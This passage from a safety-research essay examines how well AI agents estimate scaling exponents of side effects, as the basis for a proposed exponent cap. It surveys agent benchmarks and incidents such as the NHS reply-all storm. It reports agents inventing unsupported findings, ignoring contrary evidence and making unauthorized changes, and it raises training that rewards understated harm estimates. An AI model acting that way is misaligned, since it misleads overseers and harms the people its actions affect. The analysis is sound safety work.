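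They could also ask for every curve that fits the tests about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed an algorithm that finds the full range of predictions from such curves. In an artificial example, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the best possible, but at 300 times the tested range, the compute they predicted for reaching the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published datasets, the compute predicted by curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's result differed by factors of 14 to 146. This is partly because loss falls so slowly that a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Still, an agent that reports only the best-fitting curve could hide a much steeper one that fits almost as well. The steepest curve would be a safer basis for a cap, although the range covers only curves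 of the chosen form. If the agent considers only pure power laws, none of them will include the pond's cubic term.

With several action parameters, the tests also have to vary them separately. If an agent always doubles the area of fertilized land and the concentration together, and the runoff grows eightfold each time, the agent learns that the two exponents add up to 3 but not which one is larger. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines this problem in language models, using tests in which model size and data always grow in proportion. For other combinations of model size and data, Kaplan and colleagues' formula had a typical error of 0.366, although the fit's statistics implied only 0.049. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had a smaller error of 0.242, against an implied 0.048.

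A better formula can partly make up for missing combinations. *Skaling* (2026) compares a revised formula with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on the same models. With the full set of tests, the two had almost the same error on the most distant predictions, 2.32 and 2.46. With only an L-shaped subset of the tests, the revised formula's error was 1.57 and the older one's was 9.82. An agent working with a new side effect would not know in advance which formula to trust, so it would do better to test more combinations.

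## How well AI agents find scaling laws by experiment

An agent that has to respect an exponent cap may need to choose its own tests, run them and work out the exponent, with nobody checking for the mistakes that human experts have made. Several research groups have measured how well agents built on large language models do this, using simulations and records of past experiments so that badly chosen tests would do no harm.

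### Choosing experiments and paying for them

In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict the performance of large AI models from experiments on smaller ones, as Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues had done by hand. Meng's team collected 127 sets of published results and kept 30 that a standard power law fit with an R² of 0.8 or less.

In each task, the agent gets results from smaller training runs, sorted into groups such as different model designs, and predicts the results of a hidden set of larger runs. It submits one formula for all groups, though the constants may differ between groups. The formula's score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of its squared error to the squared error of always guessing the hidden runs' average. A formula that does worse than that guess gets a negative score.

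In one setting, the agent received all the smaller-scale results at the start. In the other, it received a catalogue of experiments with prices, usually the computation that the original training run took. It bought results in batches and decided when to stop. There was no spending limit, and spending did not lower the score, but the instructions told the agent that the researchers would report it. Eight agent systems attempted each task three times in each setting, for 720 runs per setting:

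| Model | Median R², all results supplied | Median R², agent buys results | Median spending (share of catalogue's total price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% |
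| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% |

The systems performed almost equally well when they were given all the data. They all did worse when they had to collect the data by experiment. Much of the decline came from runs that predicted no better than the average or produced no score, which rose from 11.4% to 31.7% of all runs.

The loss came more from which experiments the agents bought than from how they fitted the formula. In 67 of the runs with a catalogue, the agent bought everything, and these runs did about as well as the matching runs in which the agent had the data from the start.

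The agents preferred cheap experiments. Hy4-Preview typically bought 40% of the experiments for 3.4% of the total price. In one run, on a task about training settings, it bought 51 results but none for two combinations of batch size and learning rate that appeared in the hidden set, and it scored −83.3.

Using more of the budget did not guarantee a good result either. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash used almost the same share but scored very differently, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored best while using 4%. Results also varied when the same system repeated a task. R² changed sign between repeats on 20% to 47% of the tasks, depending on the system, so operators who saw one good estimate couldn't count on another.

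Meng and colleagues also tested simple rules for buying experiments, using a fixed formula and no agent. With a budget of 2% of the total price, buying the cheapest experiments in every group gave a median R² of −1.46. Taking the groups in the same order but spreading purchases over each group's price range gave −0.005. Both results are poor because the fixed formula needs far more data. But the comparison suggests that variation in scale within a group, which is also the most expensive to buy, helps most in identifying the law.

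### An exponent carried over without a test

In one of the 30 tasks, the agent had to predict how badly image models do at labeling the regions of a picture. There were 22 groups, made up of 11 model designs with two training methods each. A natural formula is

error = E + A · D^(−α)

where D is the number of training samples, E is the error that remains however much data the model gets, A sets the size of the rest, and α determines how fast the rest shrinks.

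DeepSeek V4 Pro collected eight results in each of four groups where experiments used little of its budget, to learn the shape of the curve. In each of 14 other groups, it collected only two, both at small scale. It settled on an α of 0.05 and used it for every group. Once α is fixed, two results are just enough to determine E and A, so those 14 groups had no extra data for checking α.

The run scored −10.8, so its squared error was almost 12 times that of guessing the average. The 14 barely tested groups accounted for 96.4% of this error, and some of the predictions were for 1,000 times as many samples as the agent had tested. When the number of samples grows 1,000-fold, an exponent of 0.05 shrinks the removable part of the error by 29%, while an exponent of 0.2 shrinks it by 75%. Meng and colleagues concluded that the agent had enough data points but never tested its assumption, which it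 could have checked with a few larger-scale results from those 14 groups.

An agent treating ponds could easily take the same shortcut. It can't tell from a single reference measurement in a second pond whether the exponent from the first pond still applies, and another measurement at a similar dose hardly helps.

### Altered laws of physics

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can find laws they could not have memorized. They made 108 new laws by altering the exponents and operators in 12 laws of physics, for example by turning a square into a cube. Each new law appeared in three versions, for a total of 324 tasks: alone, in a simple system, and in a complex one, where other equations stood between the agent's inputs and the measurements it got back. An answer counted as correct only if the formula had the right structure, whatever the values of its physical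 constants.

GPT-5 had the highest average of the 11 models. It found 90.3% of the easiest laws when they were tested in isolation, but only 40.3% of the hardest laws in complex systems. Between the same two settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 96.5% to 16.7%. No other model found more than 6% of the hardest laws in complex systems.

These measurements had no noise. When Zheng and colleagues added noise at a level of 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy at finding the right formula dropped by 12% to 16%, and it kept dropping as they raised the noise to 0.1. Its numerical predictions got only a little worse, because the wrong formulas it submitted still gave nearly the right numbers. Counts of dead fish are far noisier than this, and a formula with the wrong terms can fail badly at doses beyond those tested.

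A programming tool helped the weaker models but slightly hurt most of the stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell the most, from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the stronger models used the tool to refine an early guess instead of continuing to explore, but their evidence was only correlational.

All of these models are from 2025. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran NewtonBench on three newer but lighter models. Muse-Glimmer-30B averaged 66.5%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 46.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 37.7%. None of the three exceeded 12.5% on the hardest combination. GPT-5 averaged 75.9%, but the comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues ran the agents in their own setup.

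Stronger models do better on a similar test. *Unsatz* (2026) tested whether agents could discover the law in each of 80 simulated worlds without being told its form. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24. Two of those seven used about 90% of their budgets, close to GPT-6 Astra's 93%, but solved about a third as many worlds as it did.

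Meng and colleagues tested eight systems, which did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. These two may well choose experiments better than those eight did, but they are still not dependable. A second run of either model on the same world gave a different outcome 22% of the time.

### Varying one thing at a time

Ordinary software can fix some of the weakness. The program in *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) first changes one input at a time and fits the logarithm of the output to the logarithms of the inputs, which gives the language model an estimate of every exponent before it proposes a law. The program then takes a few more measurements, and the model gives its final answer in response to a fresh prompt.

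On NewtonBench tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-4.1 took 43.0 measurements per task without this program and 8.9 with it. Its average numerical error fell from 0.626 to 0.149, but the share of laws it found rose only from 37.5% to 43.1%. The program also limited how many measurements the model could request at once, which may partly explain why it took fewer. The tests used older models and data without noise.

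Agents left to themselves often test one input without holding the others fixed. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents bought observations and interventions to find the direct causes of an outcome. With more money and better tools, they tested more candidates, but in the main experiments they never held the other candidates fixed while testing one. In the nonlinear tasks, larger budgets sometimes did lead to controlled experiments. Without controlled tests, an agent may be unable to tell two inputs' exponents apart.

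It is less clear how much agents gain from sophisticated methods of choosing experiments. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) had language models propose several laws, then ran the experiment on which the laws' predictions differed most. Their system, built mainly on the small and dated GPT-4o-mini, found 67.6% of the laws in NewtonBench and used experiments two to five times as efficiently as the best competing methods. But when Mandve and Fernando compared a similar rule with choosing measurements at random, neither was consistently better at finding the law. Their program had already varied every input separately before it applied either method, which may have left little for the later measurements to add.

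### Good predictions from a poor explanation

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as gravity that follows a fractional power of distance, or invisible particles that pull on the visible ones. The agent places test particles and watches them move over several rounds, then submits a short explanation of the physics and a program that predicts the particles' paths, which are graded separately. To pass, the program's error must be below 10% of the normal variation in the paths, and a language model judge must score the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

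Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts, compared with 21.7% and 36.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's predictions were more accurate, but its explanations stopped improving after about four rounds of experiments, while Claude Opus 4.7's kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-5.5 commits to a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it.

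The agents failed mainly because they experimented too little. In one example, the agent measured at too few moments to discover that the force changed over time.

The results on noise were more encouraging than those from NewtonBench. In a world with 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well with 50% noise, and in its logs it recognized the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect. In a world with only two particles, the quality of explanations fell sharply once the noise exceeded 20%.

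*EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance on scientific problems such as the flow of ice shelves. Agents concentrated on predictive accuracy, and the best of them rivaled human scientists at it, but agents fell well short of the scientists in insight. This weakness is serious for an exponent cap because the cap has to hold at untested doses.

Practice can help agents a great deal. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote down lessons from earlier experiments for Claude Sonnet 5 to consult. Sonnet 5's explanation score rose from 0.516 to 0.853 in one DiscoverPhysics world and from 0.580 to 0.916 in another. However, the lessons came from practice in the same two worlds, and an agent facing an unfamiliar side effect would have no such practice.

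### Unsupported claims and stubborn beliefs

Yu and colleagues tested models on NewtonBench and examined how 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went wrong. In 25.1% of them, the agent made claims that its own data did not support, for example by misreading or inventing a result. In 16.9% it explored too few ideas, and in 15.7% it noticed evidence against its hypothesis but did not revise it.

EpiCompass records every hypothesis along with the experiments for and against it. It makes the agent compare several hypotheses before choosing one and review the whole record before submitting an answer. With EpiCompass, unsupported claims fell to 19.8% and failures to revise beliefs to 9.5%, while the share of laws found rose from 46.6% to 60.9%.

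Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a light model, and a stronger one might make these errors less often, but other agents make similar ones. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of agents in eight scientific fields, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of reasoning records and changed a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

An agent that believed harm was proportional to the dose might predict 10 dead fish at the pond, count 20, and keep using an exponent of 1. Operators who have the raw counts can catch this error quite easily by calculating the exponent themselves.

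### Noticing that there is something to measure

In the tests so far, the agent knew it was looking for a law or a cause, but an agent gets no such notice of side effects. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated room called LongChang in which nobody tells the agent what to look for. The agent can push, throw and lift balls and boxes, and build its own instruments. One of the 15 scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others has one altered law. In one scene, a force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object temporarily pauses the force.

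The agent has up to 100 turns to explore before it writes a report. The report counts as a discovery only if it correctly describes the altered law, including when it applies, and the agent's own experiments support every claim. Another language model judges both.

GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other 11 models made none. Some of those 11 saw the strange behavior and ignored it. In the red ball scene, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again by itself but continued its planned tests. GPT-6 Astra postponed a planned collision test to investigate and worked out the rule.

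Of GPT-6 Astra's reports, 97.6% passed the check on evidence, but most were incomplete. In one, the model correctly reported that two red balls attracted each other but did not establish how the attraction changed with distance, which a scaling exponent would describe. Claude Opus 5 described the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra's reports would be more useful to operators, who could use a well-supported partial finding to decide what to test next.

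Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered, asked it to find them, and gave it a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose to only 28.6%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the agent stopped after about 40 turns in either case.

False alarms were common too. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of all the models' reports for inventing an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. One model concluded that a gray floor tile had less friction because a ball rolled farther on it, but the ball was already moving before each push and may have started faster on that tile.

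### Informative tests and safe tests

None of these studies measured side effects. The agents predicted errors, forces and the paths of particles, and an expensive test only used up part of a budget or added to the total cost. But if agents identify a law by varying the scale of their tests, an agent studying a side effect has a problem these agents did not have, because its large-scale tests are the ones that do damage.

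Suppose an agent wants to know whether the pond chemical's harm is simply x or includes the cubic term, x + 0.01x³. Each test has 10% noise, every test uses a fresh pond, and one unit of harm is one dead fish. The agent repeats the test until the gap between the two predictions, on a log scale, is at least two standard errors. If the cubic term is real, the tests have this toll:

| Dose (kg) | Extra harm from the cubic term | Tests needed | Fish killed in total |
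|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 405 | 409 |
| 2 | 4% | 27 | 56 |
| 3 | 9% | 6 | 20 |
| 5 | 25% | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 400% | 1 | 100 |

The smallest dose is the safest for a single test, but it kills the most fish overall because the agent has to repeat the test so often. The agent can answer the question with the fewest fish killed by testing at 5 kilograms. Claude Opus 5.5's result in SLDBench v2 also suggests that useful experiments need not be the most expensive.

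The agent can't calculate this table in advance, however, because the best dose depends on the law it is trying to find. When a side effect increases more abruptly, small tests reveal less about it and large tests do more harm. Suppose the harm is really x + x⁶/100,000. At 10 kilograms this chemical also kills 20 fish, but at 5 kilograms the extra term adds only 3%, so the agent would need 43 tests there, which would kill about 220 fish. At 20 kilograms, a single test would kill 660 fish instead of 100.

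The agents in SLDBench v2 could see how much of their budget each experiment would use before running it. An agent testing a side effect would instead have to limit the harm its tests do, and that harm is what it is trying to predict. A cautious agent would therefore tend to run many small tests and few large ones, much like the rule that chose the experiments using the least budget in every group and predicted so badly.

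An agent can sometimes avoid the conflict by testing a large dose in a small copy of the pond. If the harm depends only on the concentration of the chemical, then 100 grams in a tank with a thousandth of the pond's water has the same effect as 100 kilograms in the pond. With 20 fish in the tank, about 10 would die, compared with 10,100 in the pond, and a few such tanks would give a fair estimate of the exponent at high doses. This does not work when the side effect depends on size itself, as with the chemical reactor and the announcement email.

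## Estimating exponents in open environments

An open environment, such as a company's email and databases, has no complete list of the variables, effects and other actors that matter. The announcement email is a small example of how an estimate can fail there.

### A reply-all storm

If an agent sends a message to n recipients and 1% of them reply to everybody, the total is n + 0.01n² messages. The exponent rises from 1.09 at 10 recipients to 1.99 at 10,000, where the total is about a million messages. An agent that extrapolated with the exponent from 10 recipients would expect only about 20,000. A single trial with 10 recipients probably wouldn't show even the 1.09, because there is a 90% chance that none of them replies to everybody.

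A storm of this kind hit NHSmail, the email system of England's National Health Service, in November 2016. An IT consultant wrote to a list she believed had fewer than 20 members, but a configuration error sent the message to about 840,000 accounts. According to Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017), which drew on a report by NHS Digital, the system handled 500 million emails in 75 minutes. It normally handled three to five million a day.

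The formula predicts 7 billion, about 14 times too many. The actual traffic comes to about 595 emails per account, so roughly 0.07% of recipients replied to everybody, if nobody did so twice. Silicon UK reported that hundreds of users replied asking to leave the list, which fits. (Digital Health News also mentions "tens of millions" of reply-all emails, which doesn't match the total.)

The incident gives only one point on the log-log plot, so it can't confirm the exponent. If the reply rate is 0.07% for lists of every size, the exponent at 840,000 recipients is almost exactly 2. But people may be less inclined to reply to a huge list. If the rate was 1% for lists of 10,000 and fell to 0.07% for 840,000, the number of reply messages grew with an average exponent of only 1.4 between those sizes.

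The worst error was in n, the number of recipients. An agent that believed it had 20 recipients would have calculated an exponent of at most 1.17 and stayed under almost any cap, but the real list was 42,000 times as long.

### Effects nobody listed

Estimating an exponent requires first choosing an effect variable, and software often causes changes that its users never see. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage equipment and support requests. The version studied had more than 4,000 business rules, which run automatically when a record changes. In one logged example, a single update caused 88 changes in four tables.

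In another example, a rule lowers a user's security clearance once the user has more than three assets, such as laptops. A second rule then takes away any asset that requires the higher clearance. An agent that assigns the fourth asset sees only a message that the assignment succeeded, and it could not have predicted these effects from assigning the first three.

Gupta and colleagues also asked models to predict every change that a series of tool calls would cause. They divided the number of changes on both the predicted and actual lists by the number on at least one list. GPT-5.1 averaged 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. An agent can't estimate an exponent for a change it doesn't know about. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may predict changes better.

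In a simulator, operators can find such changes by comparing the whole state before and after a call. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) did this for 128 functions in simulated services such as messaging, trading and travel booking, and found that 49 could change the state. The number of records a call changes could serve as the effect variable.

Another option is to list the changes an agent may make and count all others as side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models this way on 201 office tasks. It reports unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one trap, the user asked to move a meeting, and sending new invitations to outside partners was unauthorized.

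Neither count measures how bad a change is, and people disagree about that even in a simulator. Kovalenko and Redchych had two humans and two language models label which functions were destructive. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 functions that changed something. The models counted overwriting a file's content as deletion, but the humans did not.

Some effects depend on things that aren't in any record. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) taught agents a theory of a simulated world, and the theory later failed because of a hidden entity. When the agents had to work out the relevant variables themselves, they gave up the theory in 46.1% of episodes on average, but none of the 11 models in the basic setup proposed the hidden entity. As in LongChang, the agents found it easier to notice a problem than to identify its cause.

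### Parameters nobody varied

A setting that stays the same in every test can determine the exponent without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent tests its announcement with blind copies, so that replies go only to the sender. The total number of messages is then n + 0.01n, and the exponent is 1 at any size. More tests with blind copies would make the agent more confident in this exponent, but if it later sends the announcement to 10,000 people with the addresses visible, it will cause a hundred times as many messages as it estimated from its tests.

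In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) built a small ServiceNow system with nine tables and 25 hidden rules. An agent could edit records, watch what else changed and write down the rules it inferred. Three models recovered between 14 and 17 of the 20 rules that their notation could express. The errors came mainly from rules the agents had never triggered, and much less from rules they had misread.

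### People and systems that respond

The formula n + 0.01n² assumes that people respond only to the announcement, but they may also respond to one another's replies. Suppose each reply provokes a further 0.005% of the recipients to write to everybody. On a list of 20,000, each reply then provokes one more on average, so the exchange can continue until people lose interest or somebody stops it. Below that size, the average results are:

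| Recipients | Further replies provoked by each reply | Reply messages | Exponent of reply messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 11,000 | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2 million | 3 |
| 18,000 | 0.9 | 32 million | 11 |

A trial with 1,000 people would barely reveal the second round of replies. Automatic assistants could make the problem worse, since a program that answers every message has a far higher reply rate than people do.

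People's responses can also limit the damage. NHS Digital stopped the real storm by disabling reply-all and deleting the list, so the figure of 500 million partly reflects how quickly NHS Digital reacted. An agent that used this figure to predict the next storm would be assuming an equally quick reaction.

People also change the rules of a system after an agent has learned them. Mishra and colleagues modified one rule, added another and disabled a third without telling the agents. All three models detected the modified rule and the new one, but none discarded the rule that no longer applied. An agent could likewise keep using an outdated exponent.

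### Long delays

If the part of a side effect that scales most steeply arrives late, an early measurement gives too low an exponent. For 1,000 recipients, an agent that counts messages when only a tenth of the eventual repliers have replied would measure an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1.91. The late messages are the ones that grow as n², so the delay changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. At the pond, a late count would leave the exponent unchanged if it missed the same share of the deaths at every dose.

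Delays also let an agent scale up before it learns the results. If it doubles its mailing list every day and complaints take a week to arrive, the list is 128 times as long by the time the agent hears about the first mailing. With an exponent of 2, the number of messages has grown more than 16,000-fold.

### Tool arguments and actions that happen once

Agents act by calling tools with arguments, such as a list of recipients or an amount of money. A scaling exponent makes sense only for an argument that can take several positive values whose ratios are meaningful.

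| Argument | Exponent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | Between 1 and 2 for messages, if the reply rate is constant and nobody answers the replies | One address may stand for a long list |
| Rows to change | About 1 if every row causes the same reactions | Some rules act only above a certain count |
| Money to spend | 1 for the amount spent, often higher for losses if large orders move the price | The account may run out |
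| Number of repetitions | 0 if repeating the call changes nothing, about 1 if each repetition adds the same effect | The first call may already do all the damage |
| Permission level | None | "Read" and "administrator" are labels, not amounts |
| Which backup to delete | None | The deletion happens once |

A designer could replace a permission level with the number of files it gives access to, but a change from ordinary to administrator access may add all of them in one step. For backups, the natural parameter is the number of copies remaining. Going from three copies to two does almost no harm, but going from one to none can lose all the data, and no exponent can be computed for that step because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

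In *CAREFUL-Bench*, the command that deletes a file counts as idempotent, meaning that repeating the call leaves the state as it was after the first. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label idempotence separately from destructiveness. They call an action destructive if nobody can take it back, because it removes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email is destructive, since the recipients have read it, but an agent can send many emails and compare the results. An agent can delete the last backup only once, so it can't get the second data point it needs to estimate an exponent.

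Labels alone may not make agents more careful. When Kovalenko and Redchych added information about effects to the function descriptions in *CAREFUL-Bench*, they found no measurable change in how any of eight models behaved. Operators who know a tool's exponent should therefore enforce a limit in the software around the agent.

### Comparing cities instead of testing

Researchers can't double a city's population to measure the effect, so they compare cities of different sizes. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reported in 2007 that economic and creative output, such as the number of patents, scales superlinearly with population. Researchers have since reported and disputed similar laws for many other quantities.

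Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, fitted five statistical models to each of 15 datasets. All five contain the same power law but make different assumptions about how cities scatter around it. These are some of the exponents:

| Quantity | Log-log regression | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output, US | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
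| Economic output, Brazil | 1.04 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| Cinema visits, EU | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Number of theaters, EU | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| AIDS deaths, Brazil | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.13 |

The regression predicts that a European city ten times as large as another has 29 times as many cinema visits, but a model that fits the data better predicts ten times as many. Leitão and colleagues judged four datasets linear, four superlinear and three sublinear, and could not decide on the other four.

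The estimates disagree partly because the methods weight cities differently. Log-log regression counts a village as much as a city of a million, while one of the other models gives every person equal weight. Half of Brazil's population lives in 201 of its 5,565 municipalities, so the two methods mostly describe different places. For AIDS deaths, the exponent is about 0.6 in a model that mostly reflects small towns and about 1.04 in one that mostly reflects large cities. In 12 of the 15 datasets, none of the five models was compatible with the data, so their confidence intervals can't be used to rule out an exponent of 1.

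The estimated exponent also depends on how a city is defined. Leitão and colleagues cite a study of carbon dioxide emissions in which the exponent moved from above 1 to below 1 when the researchers switched between city limits and metropolitan areas. In another study they cite, a careful comparison of possible boundaries found almost no evidence of nonlinear scaling. *Evolution of urban scaling* (2018) also describes the exponents as highly sensitive to the definition. *Spatial interactions in urban scaling laws* (Altmann, 2020) adds that the usual analysis treats each city as unaffected by its neighbors.

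The case for superlinear economic output is stronger than these disputes suggest. All five models give similar results for the United States, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) confirms superlinear scaling for incomes in Australian cities and economic output in Brazilian municipalities. But even a reliable exponent from comparing cities may not predict what happens when one town grows, because large cities also differ from small ones in their industries, wages and history. An agent that compares big companies with small ones instead of running tests would face the same problem.

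### Chaotic environments

Chaos makes an impact penalty large for almost any action. Lindner and colleagues noted that this matters less for atypical actions, such as firing a weapon, than for typical ones, such as moving. An agent can do its work without taking atypical actions, but it has to move. A better physics engine makes the problem worse because it lets the agent foresee more of the changes its movements cause.

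A cap on the exponent can fail to exclude actions whose effects grow enormously over time. Suppose a disturbance of size x doubles every day until it is as large as the normal variation in the weather. If it has not reached that ceiling after 30 days, it is about a billion times its original size but still proportional to x, so its exponent is 1. Once it reaches the ceiling, its size no longer depends on x, so the exponent is 0. An exponent cap of 1 would allow every action here, because the growth over time changes only the constant that multiplies x.

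One response to chaos is to measure only coarse features, such as total demand instead of each customer's purchases. Lindner and colleagues objected that coarse features can still be sensitive to small disturbances, and that an advanced AI may have good reasons to switch to finer ones. The first objection holds for a single outcome, but an average over many outcomes can be much steadier. For example, the share of people who reply to an announcement may be quite predictable even though nobody can predict which people will.

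Averaging takes a lot of data, though. Suppose monthly rainfall averages 100 millimeters with a standard deviation of 40, months are independent, and an agent's cloud seeding adds 20 millimeters on average. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs 32 months with seeding and 32 without. If seeding adds only 1 millimeter, it needs 12,800 months of each, which is more than a thousand years of each. Estimating an exponent requires such a comparison at two or more levels of seeding. Chaos therefore acts as noise that can make the exponent of an average effect impractical to measure, but it doesn't make that exponent high or meaningless. An accurate simulation can supply thousands of months of data quickly.

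An average can also hide the outcome people care about most. As Lindner and colleagues pointed out, it rarely matters if an agent changes the weather by moving around, unless it causes a hurricane. A few extra hurricanes might hardly affect average rainfall, so the designer should use the probability of a hurricane as the effect variable. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% per season would take about 1,200 seasons with the agent's action and as many without. Even then, the probability could jump at an untested threshold.

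### When an estimate is usable

An estimate is much more trustworthy when people know the mechanism behind the side effect. In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) asked four frontier models to predict what an action would change in simulated company systems. The predictions overlapped with the actual changes by 10% to 11% when the models couldn't see the business rules, and by 38% to 42% when they could. Even with the rules, the models often failed to work out the consequences.

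The agents that Mishra and colleagues tested did better, with overlaps of 76% to 90%. They could run experiments and read the rules, and the system always reacted the same way to the same action. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show how much the experiments helped. But they suggest that agents can predict side effects fairly well in a small, predictable system.

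Software must also enforce an upper limit on x. Without one, an agent that means to email 20 people may email 840,000, and an estimate made for 20 will not bound the side effects. NHSmail's supplier, Accenture, had agreed to limit how many emails a user could send at once but had not delivered the feature by the time of the incident.

An agent needs feedback on its side effects before it scales up its actions. In *World of Workflows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 4% of its tasks without breaking a constraint when it saw only the tools' replies, and 30% when it also saw a log of every change to the database. A log like this would let an agent measure an exponent from changes it would not otherwise see.

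Finally, the tests should be reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably recognize, prevent or recover from harmful effects. It also notes that some effects, such as leaking a password, can't be undone. An agent should therefore work on a copy that operators can reset. Operators may have to insist on this, since *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found many agents reluctant to use a simulator even when it would have improved their predictions. Some agents that did use one simulated only a single future, but estimating an exponent requires at least two values of x.

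A price update in a company database can meet all four conditions. The agent can read the rules, the operators can limit the update to 50,000 rows, a log can show every change within seconds, and the agent can try 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows on a copy. An announcement to the whole company doesn't meet them all, because nobody would reply to a test announcement sent on a copy of the mail server. For announcements, a direct limit on the number of recipients is safer than an estimated exponent.

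## When the constrained agent makes the estimate

Lopez's proposal depends on an unbiased estimate of the exponent. Even an honest agent can fail to provide one, because an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate tends to pick one whose exponent it has underestimated. If low estimates also earn reward, training may teach the agent to produce them.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 actions, all with a true exponent of 2. It estimates each exponent with a standard error of 0.3, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest estimate is low only because its error is the most negative.

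Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They described how decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average, even though no single estimate is biased. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes how, when the goal is to minimize something, the lowest estimated cost tends to understate the true cost.

A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) also applies to exponents. Let A be the action with the lowest estimate and B the action with the lowest true exponent. A's estimate is no higher than B's, and A's true exponent is no lower than B's, so A's error (estimate minus true exponent) is no higher than B's. B's error averages zero, so A's averages zero or less.

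The bias grows with the number of actions, n. According to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the most extreme of n normal errors averages about (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard errors. For 100 actions this is 2.5, so with a standard error of 0.3, the lowest exponent estimate is on average 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 too low. If the agent then extrapolates to 100 times the tested dose, it understates the harm by a factor of 100^0.75, or about 32.

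| Actions compared | Average error of the lowest estimate | Harm understated at 100 times the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | not at all |
| 2 | −0.17 | 2.2 times |
| 10 | −0.46 | 8 times |
| 100 | −0.75 | 32 times |
| 1,000 | −0.97 | 88 times |

The bias is largest when the true exponents are equal, because the agent then chooses on noise alone. It shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options one standard error apart, they originally gave an average disappointment of 0.22 standard errors. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in their simulation.

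Shared errors weaken the curse. If half the error variance comes from something that affects all 100 estimates equally, such as a faulty scale, the bias falls from 0.75 to 0.53. The shared error still shifts every estimate, but choosing the lowest estimate doesn't increase that error.

An agent that never looks for the lowest exponent can still suffer from the curse, because a cap also selects for low estimates. Suppose the cap is 2 and all 100 actions have a true exponent of 2.5. About five will pass by luck, each with an estimate at least 0.5 too low. At 100 times the dose, an error of that size understates the harm at least tenfold.

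### When a low estimate earns reward

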